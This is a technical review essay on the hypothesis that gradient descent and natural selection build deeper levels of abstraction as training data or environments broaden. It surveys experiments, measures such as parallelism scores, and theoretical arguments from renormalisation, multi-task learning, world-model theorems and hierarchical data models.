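# Do gradient descent and evolution build more abstract representations as their data get broader?

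## What the hypothesis claims and how abstraction is measured

The recursive-abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that a process which improves a system in small steps, without planning ahead, has to build higher levels of abstraction into that system as the data or environments become more varied. It covers both gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks, and natural selection. Abstraction is the degree to which an internal description of many cases keeps what they share and drops, or sets apart, what differs between them.

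In a small experiment, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (*Absolute abstraction*, 2024, revised March 2026) trained auto-encoders, which are networks that compress an input into a short code and then rebuild the input from that code. The inputs were 784-pixel images, and the code had twelve units in every network. The researchers trained some networks only on scans of the handwritten digit 2, and others on increasingly broad collections that added shifted and rotated 2s, then all ten digits, then letters, and finally pictures of clothing.

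When the network has to represent only 2s, its twelve units can record details such as the slant of the stroke or the size of the loop. When the same units must also represent shoes and the letter Q, some of them have to distinguish between kinds of things, which leaves less room for the slant of a 2. The hypothesis is that something like this happens generally, and again at each new level.

### Optimizers, layers and features

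A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, engineers define an error, such as the difference between an image and its reconstruction. Gradient descent computes which small change to each parameter would lower the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. Each step depends only on the slope at the current position. Natural selection also depends only on present conditions. Organisms differ in inherited traits, carriers of some traits leave more offspring, and those traits spread. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes both as outer processes that edit inner ones. In its examples, gradient descent edits a program that plays Pac-Man, and natural selection edited the brain. However, gradient descent computes the direction of improvement, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether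 they help, and selection acts on them afterwards.

Gradient descent and evolution are both optimizers that work in steps. Neither can move toward a distant solution just because it is good. They can reach a complex solution if its parts already bring some gain, called an intermediate reward, but may never reach one that helps only once it is complete. So a good argument about what the best solution would contain may not establish what an optimizer will find.

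A network computes in successive layers, and its depth is the number of layers. The pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer is that layer's representation of the input. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the representation responds to. In the textbook picture of vision, early layers respond to edges, later layers to wheels, and even later layers to cars. Capacity is how much a representation or a network can store.

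Breadth is the variety of the data, not their quantity. In a companion experiment, Orientale Caputo and colleagues shifted and rotated images of the digit 2 to make a set of 60,000, the same size as the full collection of ten digits. The full collection is broader because it includes all ten digits.

### One name, four claims

The name is only a label. It appears to have no founding paper, and researchers in several fields have reached versions of the idea in their own vocabularies. The idea also contains four claims that can be true or false separately:

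- Abstraction arises. An optimizer working on structured data produces representations that keep what cases share, although nobody designed them to.
- Abstraction is recursive. Higher-level features form out of lower-level ones, as a car detector might combine the outputs of wheel and window detectors.
- Abstraction grows with breadth. More varied data lead to higher levels, other things being equal.
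- Abstraction is necessary. An optimizer that does well on sufficiently varied data cannot avoid it.

If a network went from pixels to a general category in one step, that would support the claim that abstraction arises but count against the claim that it builds up recursively. Even if networks became more abstract as their data got broader in every experiment so far, that would not prove that they must.

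Most of the hypothesis comes from three sources. Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays the video game CoinRun and proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction when and only when its training data vary enough at that level. Their hypothesis does not address whether one level grows out of another. Orientale Caputo and colleagues go further. They argue that truly abstract representations need breadth as well as depth, and that as both increase, representations approach a single universal form that no longer depends on what the data are about. Their argument is theoretical and concerns an ideal representation rather than one learned by gradient descent. In *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, Thane Ruthenis extends the diversity hypothesis to environments whose rules vary. Ruthenis argues that if there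 are enough sets of rules, storing separate heuristics for each takes more memory than learning how to build and use models in general, so the efficient solution contains a model of modelling. This is the strongest version of the necessity claim, though Ruthenis labels the whole essay speculative.

*The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a related idea in biology, that self-replication compresses and rebuilds genetic information across layers of abstraction, much as a stack of autoencoders would. It focuses more on the layers and how mutations move among them than on the variety of environments.

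### Depth alone, and natural abstractions

The breadth claim is partly a reply to an older emphasis on depth. Soon after deep networks became trainable, *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gave two reasons for stacking layers. First, deep networks re-use features, and the number of ways to combine them, counted as paths through the network, can grow exponentially with depth. Second, deep networks "can potentially lead to" more abstract features in higher layers, because people can often define abstract concepts in terms of less abstract ones.

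Bengio and colleagues assume that the world is hierarchical. They also assume that many tasks share factors, which already concerns breadth. They don't claim that depth alone yields abstraction, though people sometimes remember the hypothesis that way, or that a deep network trained only on 2s would learn the concept of a written symbol. Orientale Caputo and colleagues accept that abstraction increases with depth but deny that depth is enough.

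The natural abstraction hypothesis, from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is a different claim that is easily confused with this one. *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes abstraction in practice as summarizing the information about some part of the world that is relevant far away from it. For example, a person across the room needs to know whether a door is open, but not the positions of its atoms. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on approximately the same ones.

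That claim is about which abstractions a system learns, while the recursive-abstraction hypothesis is about how many levels of abstraction it builds. Two networks could both build many levels and end up with different concepts, or both could learn the same edge detectors and nothing more abstract. Ruthenis connects the two ideas by proposing that a network learns only the natural abstractions its training requires, so the breadth of that training determines how many of them it learns.

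Whether different learners converge on the same abstractions is disputed. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* favours a weaker claim, that learners under similar pressures in similar environments reach similar abstractions, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies. This similarity may break when the architecture or the training changes. The essay's main example is an image classifier that agrees with people about ordinary photographs of apples but labels one a toaster after an alteration people can barely see. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives a simpler example of two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first forms the concept "blue". Defenders of natural abstractions would probably attribute this to the cameras, but it is then unclear which differences between learners they would count against their view.

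### Measures of abstraction

Researchers who report that a network became "more abstract" have usually measured one of several different things.

Invariance is the oldest measure of abstraction. A feature is invariant to position if its activity stays the same when the object moves. Bengio and colleagues described abstract concepts as generally invariant to most local changes in the input. A cat detector that also reacts to lighting does not meet this standard.

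The parallelism score measures how consistently a network encodes a concept across contexts. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) brought it into neuroscience, and *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains it with shape and colour. Subtracting a layer's average activity over all red circles from its average over all red squares gives the vector from "circle" to "square" among red things. The same subtraction for blue things gives a second vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two.

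Suppose the layer has only two units. Red circles produce the activity (1, 1) and red squares produce (3, 1), so the red arrow from circle to square is (2, 0). If blue circles produce (1, 4) and blue squares produce (3, 4), the blue arrow is also (2, 0) and the score is 1, because changing the colour shifts the activity for both shapes by the same amount. If blue squares produce (1, 6) instead, the blue arrow is (0, 2), which is at a right angle to the red one, and the score is 0. Arrows pointing in opposite directions give a score of −1.

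By this measure, adding layers can raise or lower abstraction. In the simplified linear networks that Yang and colleagues solved exactly, extra layers move the final score away from the raw inputs' score and towards the training targets' score. Depth therefore raises abstraction when the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and lowers it when they are less abstract. The score also varies between layers, and during training it can rise close to 1 and then fall back. It even differs within a layer, before and after the nonlinearity (the nonlinear function applied to each unit's output). When Yang and colleagues switched off one nonlinearity in Gemma 4, an open language model, the score rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested.

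A more practical test is whether a classifier transfers to new conditions. Researchers might train a simple classifier to tell squares from circles using only red examples, then test it on blue ones. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports a version with eight conditions, four on each side of a distinction. The classifier learns from three conditions on each side and is tested on the remaining two. The study also reports ordinary decoding accuracy, where the training and test examples come from the same conditions. High decoding accuracy with poor transfer would mean that the information is present in a form tied to its context.

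Parallelism and transfer usually increase together. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports that models with higher parallelism scores tended to do better on new combinations of shape and colour, though it notes that another quantity it tracked might explain part of the trend. Yang and colleagues approximate the error on blue examples as Φ(−αd), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the parallelism score, and d is half the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, divided by the spread of the blue examples along the classifier's axis. With d = 2, a score of 1 gives an error of about 2 percent and a score of 0.5 gives about 16 percent. If d doubles to 4, a score of 0.5 also gives about 2 percent. Two networks with very different scores can therefore transfer equally well if the one with the lower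 score is less noisy.

Orientale Caputo and colleagues measure something else entirely: the distance between a network's representation and a reference distribution, which they call the Hierarchical Feature Model. Treat each unit as on or off and rank the units from the coarsest feature to the finest. In the reference model the probability of a pattern s depends only on m, the rank of its finest active feature:

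h(s) = e^(−gm) / Z

Here g sets how quickly detail becomes rare, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Once m is known, the coarser features are as random as coin tosses. The researchers relabel the network's units to get the closest match, then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions that is zero when they are identical.

In the auto-encoders of the opening example, this distance shrank as the data broadened and as the networks deepened. In deep belief networks, an older design that researchers train one layer at a time, it shrank at first and then grew again as more kinds of data were added. The authors call the range of breadth they tried rather limited. The measure is intentionally independent of content, so a code could lie close to the reference model without separating shoes from letters. A small distance indicates abstraction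 only if one accepts their argument that the reference model is the endpoint of abstraction.

Abstraction can also be measured with human ratings. A person looks at the inputs that most excite a feature and judges whether they have something in common. The diversity hypothesis implies this measure because it is about interpretable features. But an edge detector is perfectly interpretable even though it is at the bottom of the hierarchy, and people may give a high-level feature a low rating if they have no word for it.

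The most fundamental difference among the measures is whether a representation must discard information to count as abstract. Invariance to colour requires discarding colour, but a code that keeps colour on its own axis, separate from shape, can still have a perfect parallelism score for shape. Bengio and colleagues recommended separating factors rather than deleting them, because one rarely knows in advance which details a later task will need. Bernardi and colleagues found brain representations that were both abstract and high-dimensional, so a brain can generalize without discarding all other information. The argument from fixed capacity, however, assumes that fine detail is lost to make room for coarse distinctions. In a network with plenty of capacity, broader data might increase parallelism without changing invariance, and whether that would support the hypothesis depends on which definition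 of abstraction one chose beforehand.

### What would count against each claim

A network that performs well on varied data but whose representation transfers no better than an untrained copy's would be strong evidence against the claim that abstraction arises. The comparison with an untrained copy matters because raw inputs already have a parallelism score, which a network can inherit without learning a more abstract representation.

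An abstraction score that rises from layer to layer is not enough to establish recursion, since each layer could be discarding noise without combining earlier features. If car detectors are built from wheel and window detectors, disabling the wheel and window detectors should impair the car detectors. A high-level feature that survives the removal of its supposed parts, or that forms before them, would be evidence against recursion.

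To test whether abstraction grows with breadth, an experimenter has to vary the breadth of the data while holding the number of examples, the depth and the capacity fixed. If abstraction then stays level or falls, that counts against the claim. In the belief networks, abstraction already falls when the data are broadest. In one series the representation collapsed when Orientale Caputo and colleagues added natural images, which they attribute to limited capacity. That is plausible, but if every reversal can be attributed to capacity, no result could refute the claim, so capacity has to be measured independently.

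Necessity is the easiest of the four claims to refute, because one sound counterexample is enough. The counterexample would be a system that does well on broad data, including new cases, without the abstraction in question. This could happen in two ways. The best solution may not be abstract, for instance when the system has ample capacity and can store many special rules with little penalty. Or the best solution may be abstract, but the optimizer stops at another that scores nearly as well, because no series of steps that each improve the score leads to the best one.

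## Arguments that the best solution for broad data is abstract

This section covers what gradient descent and natural selection would find if they never got stuck. Several researchers have argued that the best solution for sufficiently varied data is abstract, or that any system that does well enough on such data must contain some abstraction. They define "abstract" and "best" differently, so their arguments don't combine into a single theorem, and some of the arguments support less of the hypothesis than they seem to.

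### Renormalisation

Physicists use renormalisation to calculate how a material looks from further and further away. They average over the smallest details, rescale the result to its original size, and repeat. Materials that differ in their details often end up with the same description, called a fixed point because another round leaves it unchanged.

Researchers had long compared the averaging step to what happens in successive layers of a deep network. Orientale Caputo and colleagues add the rescaling step, which they identify with broader data. In their theory a representation is a probability distribution over strings of n features, each either on or off, ordered from the coarsest to the finest. One round changes the distribution as follows:

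1. Add a new coarsest feature that is on half the time and is independent of all the existing features.
2. Move a fraction α of the probability to the featureless string, in which every feature is off. The value of α has to keep the coding cost, which is the average number of bits needed to describe an item, the same as before the round.
3. Drop the finest feature.

They illustrate this with the discovery of a new continent. Naturalists who have classified the animals of one continent need a new broad distinction to describe those of another. If their descriptions cannot get any longer, the naturalists must stop recording some differences between closely related species. The featureless string stands for a typical animal that needs no special description.

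In an example with three features, 011 stands for an item whose coarsest feature is off and whose other two features are on, and α is fixed at 1/2. One round turns 011 into 101 or 001, with probability 1/4 each, or resets it to 000 with probability 1/2. After three rounds, every digit comes from a coin toss or a reset during those rounds, so the original distribution has no influence. The result is the fixed point, which has an average code length of about 1.6 bits. In the full procedure, α changes from round to round and convergence is gradual, but any starting distribution with that average code length converges to the same fixed point.

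The fixed point is almost the Hierarchical Feature Model, the reference distribution e^(−gm)/Z, where m is the position of the finest active feature. Setting α to 1/2 corresponds to e^(−g) = 1/4, so each increase of one in m divides the probability by four.

| Strings | m | Fixed point (each string) | Hierarchical Feature Model (each string) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 67.2% | 69.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 17.2% | 17.4% |
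| 010, 110 | 2 | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| 001, 011, 101, 111 | 3 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The columns differ because the fixed point mixes 23 parts of the model with one part of a uniform distribution. The uniform part shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. The reverse procedure, which keeps only the items that have the coarsest feature and adds a new finest one, has exactly the Hierarchical Feature Model as its fixed point. In the example, the strings that start with 1 have probabilities in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1 : 1, as in the same model with one fewer feature.

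The theory also suggests that depth alone is not enough. If each round only removed features, the code would degenerate until either every item was featureless or every feature was random. In this theory, broader data supply the detail needed to replace what is lost.

However, this result depends largely on an assumption about how broader data add features. The coarser features in the Hierarchical Feature Model are coin tosses once m is known because the derivation adds a coin toss at every round. The claim that the final code is independent of the data also follows from this assumption, since after enough rounds the code consists only of features that the procedure added.

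Orientale Caputo and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that if capacity is scarce, each feature should carry a full bit and repeat nothing the others convey. They also argue that learning should start without prior assumptions about new data. This is a reasonable description of an ideal code, but the features of new data may not fit it. If the new data make up 1 percent of the collection, a feature that marks them carries only about 0.08 bits. If someone adds pictures of clothing to handwritten digits, "is clothing" will be correlated with features the network already has, such as large filled areas.

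A network could redefine its features to remove these correlations, but the new features might no longer correspond to parts and wholes. A wheel makes a car more likely, whereas an active fine feature in the Hierarchical Feature Model gives no information about any coarser one. In the theory, such relationships are in the parameters that turn the code back into data. So even if the argument is right about the code, it does not show that higher-level features develop from lower-level ones. The argument's assumptions are strong, so we have to rely mainly on experiments to learn whether real networks approach the model as their data broaden.

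### Many tasks, few variables

*Disentangling representations through multi-task learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) bases its argument on the questions a system has to answer rather than on the system's capacity. Suppose a fruit has a ripeness and a calorie content, each a number between −0.5 and 0.5. The system never observes these numbers directly. It receives a series of noisy measurements that have passed through a complicated transformation, as light from a fruit does on its way to becoming an image. It then answers several yes-or-no questions, each dividing the plane of possible fruits with a straight line. The system is optimal if it gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question.

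Those probabilities contain more than the answers. If the best estimate of the fruit's position is far from a dividing line, the system should be nearly certain, and if it is close to the line, the probability should be near one half. The formula is approximately

probability of "yes" = Φ(d√t / σ)

where d is the distance of the estimate from the line, counted as positive on the "yes" side, t is the number of measurements, σ is the size of the noise and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Anyone who knows the noise can therefore work backwards from the probability to the distance.

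For example, suppose σ/√t is 0.1. The system answers 84 percent when asked whether the ripeness is above zero, so its ripeness estimate is 0.1. It answers 97.7 percent when asked whether 0.6 times the ripeness plus 0.8 times the calorie content is above zero, so its estimate of that sum is 0.2. The calorie estimate must then be (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1)/0.8 = 0.175, which means the two answers are enough to work out both hidden numbers.

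The general theorem extends this to D hidden variables. If there are at least D tasks whose boundaries face in independent directions, any optimal system must encode its best estimate of all D variables. If the output function is shaped like a sigmoid, as it is in many networks, a linear readout of the internal activity can approximately recover that estimate. Each variable is guaranteed to have its own direction, at right angles to the others, only when there are many more tasks than variables and the boundaries are random.

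This gives breadth a precise role, but not the one it has in the hypothesis. The number of independent directions among the tasks is what matters, because a hundred questions about ripeness would reveal only ripeness. Once that number reaches D, further tasks cannot add another variable, but they make the directions more orthogonal. If the errors in the system's answers are independent, further tasks also reduce the error of the estimate, which falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

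The noise is necessary because without it the correct probabilities would all be 0 or 1, and would show only which side of each line the fruit was on, not how far it was from the line. The theorem therefore applies to systems with well-calibrated uncertainty, not to every system that gets the answers right.

The first part of the theorem is also nearly circular. If the outputs determine the hidden variables, then anything that produces the outputs contains those variables, even a table that lists the right probabilities for every possible series of measurements. The result about linear readout is more informative, because it concerns the format of the information. But it applies only to the activity just before the answers, and the theorists chose the variables in advance, as a flat list. If ripeness was itself built up from colour and softness, the theorem would not show that.

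In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (2025, revised March 2026), Wang, Johnston and Fusi prove a stronger result about format for a narrower class of systems. They measure abstraction by the parallelism score. One of their examples is a set of handwritten digits, each labeled as odd or even and as small or large.

These labels make four classes. The parallelism score is 1 if the hidden layer places the four class averages at the corners of a square, and about 0 if it places them at the corners of a tetrahedron, with every pair equally far apart. A linear readout can recover both labels equally well from either shape, so good performance on the two tasks does not imply an abstract format.

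In their networks, a small penalty on the size of the weights breaks the tie. With that penalty, every global minimum of the error has a parallelism score of exactly 1. Each hidden unit responds to one value of one label, such as "odd", and all the digits in a class produce the same activity, so the hidden layer doesn't distinguish a 1 from a 3, which are both small and odd. This solution is abstract by the strictest definition, because it separates the labelled variables and discards all other information.

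The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, at least two hidden units per label and the same number of examples in every class. The inputs must be uncorrelated, or vary at least as much in directions related to the labels as in unrelated ones. If the unrelated variation is larger, it also influences the hidden layer, and the proof no longer applies. The result depends less on the activation function, and extends to saturating functions such as tanh in the limit of very wide layers. Wang and colleagues also extend it to deeper networks.

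None of this gives much support to the breadth claim. The predicted score is 1 whether there are two labels or two hundred, and Yang and colleagues remark that the number of concepts doesn't affect the theory's predictions. With a single label the score is undefined, because there is no second context to compare. More importantly, the labels are the hidden variables, so the training targets are already perfectly abstract. The theorem shows how a hidden layer can take on the geometry of the targets, but it doesn't cover a network that has to discover useful categories for itself.

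### Agents that cope with change

Another approach is to work out what a system must contain if it keeps performing well when its environment changes. A precursor is the good regulator theorem of 1970. As *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out, this theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. The paper sets out to prove the stronger claim that people often cite the theorem for, which is that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

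Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment whose variables affect each other. The environment can shift when something intervenes on a variable, for example by fixing its value. The agent learns which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. They prove that if the agent's decisions earn the highest possible average payoff under each of a large enough set of shifts, then those decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model includes which variables affect which, and how strongly, even for variables the agent never observes.

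The proof uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a doctor might have to decide whether to give patients a drug that is worth +3 to an infected patient and −3 to a healthy one, without knowing who is infected. Everybody in one ward is infected, and everybody in another has been vaccinated. If the two groups are mixed, and the doctor stops giving the drug when vaccinated patients make up 60 percent of the ward, then at that point the gain from the infected group, 0.4 × 3, must equal the loss from the vaccinated group. The drug therefore loses 2 per vaccinated patient on average, which is only possible if one vaccinated patient in six is infected. Anyone who watches the doctor's decisions can calculate how well the vaccine works, even though the doctor has never stated it.

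If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links. When the regret (the shortfall from optimal) is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

The theorem's requirements are demanding. The agent must handle interventions on every variable in the environment, and mixtures of those interventions, and the observer must know the payoff function. The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment variables on which the payoff depends. This excludes most ordinary behaviour over time, although Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove the restriction. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but never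 its average.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn to agents that act over time. Their agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, and it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. From its choices they can recover the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another state, with an error of at most

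√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.02 when n is 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one has an error of at most about 0.03 over 1,001 steps, so lengthening the tasks lowers the bound more than making the agent more reliable does.

The method has the agent choose between two goals that it cannot pursue together. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and a well-chosen series of such pairs narrows down the probability. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small subset of the possible goals.

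A variety of goals is not enough on its own for an agent's behaviour to reveal a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues also consider a short-sighted agent that is optimal for every goal concerning the immediate result of its next action. They prove that its behaviour gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. This is presumably because the agent can pick the better action without knowing how much better it is.

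The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and has fixed rules, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion still holds when the agent sees only part of it.

Both results have the same weakness as support for the recursive-abstraction hypothesis. They prove that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, which Richens and Everitt call informational equivalence, but they do not locate that model in any part of the agent. A policy that was just a vast list of situations and responses would count as containing a world model if its responses were good enough.

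The model is not necessarily abstract, either. In the causal theorem, an agent that copes with more shifts probably needs a more complete model, and one with lower regret needs a more accurate model, both of which add detail. The causal model is abstract in the sense that it leaves out whatever has no influence on the payoff, but it keeps every weak link that might matter. The model recovered in the 2025 work describes single steps between states, the environment's lowest level of description, though it can omit rare transitions and can be sparser for an agent with short-term goals. In this respect, harder tasks favour more detailed models, whereas in the renormalisation argument the fixed coding cost forces detail out.

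### From many rules to a model of modelling

Of these arguments, only the one in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* moves from one level of abstraction to the next. Ruthenis imagines a thousand agents, each trained on one game, and a manager that decides which agent should play. A single agent that plays all thousand games has to do the work of this group in less memory. The specialists have in common that each wins under its own game's rules, so a compressed summary of them would be a procedure that takes a set of rules and works out how to win.

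Many environments contain something like a thousand games because their levels follow different rules. In Ruthenis's example, mathematicians doing trigonometry treat the cosine as an object with its own properties instead of manipulating the axioms of set theory. They then build further objects out of it, and cannot know in advance how many levels there will be. A learner in that position would benefit from a general ability to model unfamiliar levels, which is where the model of modelling comes from.

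Ruthenis supports the step from many rules to a general procedure with a formula from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues ask when training will produce a system that itself searches through possible actions or plans, instead of applying stored rules. They measure the effort of choosing a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates.

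Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on stored rules, which it has to divide among N different cases. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits of its own whenever a case comes up. The total effort available for each case is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the best system has the x that makes this total as large as possible, with f(x) no greater than P.

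For example, if P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best x is N/2 until x reaches 10, when the search procedure takes up the whole budget.

| Number of cases, N | Best x | Bits of stored rules per case | Total per case | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Search is barely worth having with two cases, but it doubles the total with twenty. The choice of f affects how the best system changes as N rises. If each bit of search took a fixed k bits to build, the best system would switch abruptly from no search to only search when N passed k. But for any f, the best x never falls as N rises.

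That conclusion depends on an assumption Hubinger and colleagues state openly, that each case needs a completely distinct policy. The search procedure works for all N cases and takes the same effort to build however many there are, while a stored rule works for only one. So in the formula, cases can share only a search procedure, even though the hypothesis is about what varied cases have in common. A thousand platform games might all reward a rule such as "avoid whatever moves towards you", which is an abstraction but involves no search.

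Suppose half the effort spent on stored rules helps every case in full, and only the other half has to be divided among the cases. The total per case becomes (P − f(x))(½ + ½/N) + x. With the same P and f, the best x for twenty cases falls from 10 to about 0.95, and it never rises above 1 however many cases there are, so effort is still better spent on shared rules. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect much search in environments with a lot of common structure, which is where one would most expect abstraction.

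Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model and mention several other problems with it. The value of N depends on how one divides an environment into cases. Two levels of a game could count as different because their walls are in different places, or as the same because the rules are identical. The computing power available when the system runs also limits x. They also make a separate argument, based on compression, that requires hardly any variety in the data. The list of turns through one very long maze may take more space to write down than a general method for solving mazes, so an optimizer that strongly favours short programs might find the general method from a single maze. If that is right, pressure towards simplicity can lead to a general solution, as breadth can.

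Search also differs from abstraction. A chess program can search through millions of positions described square by square. Ruthenis still has to show that a system that searches would also construct new levels of description and search within those. The thousand-games story makes this plausible if memory is limited, but Ruthenis doesn't calculate how limited it has to be. A system with plenty of memory could store a separate set of rules for each of the thousand games and lose nothing on the games it was trained on. It would do badly on a new game, but the training score doesn't include new games.

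### What the proofs leave to training

The renormalisation argument describes what an ideal code would look like after repeated broadening, without specifying an optimizer that would produce it. Wang and colleagues start from an error that gradient descent can lower, but they assume that training has reached a global minimum. In their simulations, training came close, with parallelism scores near 1. But when Yang and colleagues followed a deep convolutional network as it learned from pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the parallelism score levelled off well below 1.

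The theorems about tasks and agents are less exposed to this problem, because they take the form "if a system performs this well, it contains this information". They apply to a trained network or an animal as much as to an ideal system, provided that it performs that well. But they do not show that training will produce such a system. Richens and Everitt point out that an incentive to learn a causal model does not ensure that an agent learns one. Sometimes the data make learning one impossible. If a network is trained only on how often symptoms and diseases occur together, it generally cannot tell which causes which, and no amount of optimization will make it robust to changes in either.

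Hubinger and colleagues describe search procedures as difficult for training to reach. A search procedure may bring no intermediate reward until most of its parts are in place, and until then it takes up capacity that stored rules could use immediately.

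## Mathematical models of how gradient descent builds features in layers

Gradient descent can build features level by level only if the lower levels reduce the error before the higher ones exist. Theorists study when this happens by training networks on artificial data whose levels they designed. They can then check which levels a network has learned and how many examples it needed.

### Finding synonyms by counting

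Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Each class expands into a short sequence of high-level features, each of those into a sequence of lower-level features, and so on down to the symbols the network receives. For example, a picture of a person might expand into a face, a body and a background, and the face into eyes, a nose and a mouth. Each feature has several alternative expansions, called synonyms. The expansion rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and no two features share an expansion, so every input has exactly one correct class.

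Suppose there are eight classes, three levels of expansion and eight possible features at each level. Each class or feature can expand into any of eight synonymous pairs of features from the level below. An input is then a string of eight symbols, and all 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible strings can occur. The network is trained only on the strings and their classes, with no direct information about the features in between.

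Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn such a task once the number of training examples reaches about

P* = n_c m^L

where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms and L is the number of levels. They counted a task as learned when the error on new inputs fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. In the example, P* is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible strings. The saving increases quickly with the number of levels:

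| Levels | Symbols per input | Possible inputs | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

Networks with only two layers had to train on a significant fraction of all possible inputs before they learned the task.

The first two symbols of the string illustrate where the saving comes from. They can form 64 pairs, eight for each of the eight features one level up. If the pairs were unrelated to the classes, each class would account for 12.5 percent of the strings that start with a given pair. But the rules are random, so some features happen to be more common in some classes, and the real percentages typically differ from 12.5 by roughly four percentage points.

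Synonymous pairs have exactly the same percentages, because the class affects which feature appears but not which synonym stands for it. Pairs from different features almost always have different percentages, so a learner can identify synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each class.

With 4,096 examples, each pair occurs at the start of a string about 64 times, or eight times per class. The random error in a count of eight is about 1/√8, or 35 percent, which is as large as the typical difference between features. P* is the number of examples at which the random error equals the real differences, so the differences are undetectable with far fewer examples and obvious with far more.

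Gradient descent does this counting implicitly. Cagnetta and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer network that receives only one pair of symbols. In the first training step, each hidden unit's response to a pair changes by an amount that depends only on how often that pair has occurred with each class. With enough data, synonyms therefore produce the same response. Once a network treats synonyms alike, the eight symbols amount to four features, and the same process can reduce these to two and then to a class.

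To test whether full networks work this way, the researchers replaced features with their synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. In networks with enough training data, swapping synonyms at the lowest level hardly changed the activity from the second layer onwards. Swaps one level up stopped having an effect from the third layer, and swaps at the top level from the fourth. A network that jumped straight from symbols to classes would have become insensitive to all three swaps at the same layer. This is good evidence for the recursive part of the hypothesis, in data that are hierarchical by design.

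The model gives less support to the claim about breadth. The expansion rules fix the number of levels, so adding classes or synonyms does not create a higher one. Extra synonyms also make the existing levels harder to learn. According to the formula, if each feature in the example had four synonyms, 8 × 4³ = 512 examples would be enough for a network to learn to treat synonyms alike. A network with 2,000 examples would therefore learn this with four synonyms per feature but not with eight. Some variety is necessary, because if every feature had only one expansion, each class would be a single string and there would be nothing to abstract from. Beyond that, more variety produces abstraction only if the number of examples grows with it.

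It is unclear how closely real data resemble this model. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. By their formula, a network would then need about 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But that range is wide, and they chose numbers of levels and synonyms that seemed reasonable instead of measuring them in the photographs.

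### Proofs for deep networks

The formula for P* came from experiments and approximate calculations. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network (one that applies the same filters at every position in the input) can learn the model from about m^L examples, ignoring slower-growing factors.

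Their method trains one layer at a time, starting from the bottom:

1. The layer learns to predict the class from a single group of neighbouring symbols. This is a simple regression problem that gradient descent can solve reliably.
2. After training, the layer's output for each group is approximately the list of class probabilities for that group. Synonyms have the same list, so the list can stand for the hidden feature.
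3. A fixed random transformation makes the representations of different groups nearly perpendicular to each other, and the next layer treats the results as its own symbols.

Training the bottom layer takes most of the data. In the three-level example, the layers need examples in a ratio of roughly 512 to 64 to 8, from bottom to top, because the class has less influence on features further from it. Ren and colleagues also prove that small errors in one layer do not grow out of control as they pass through the next ones.

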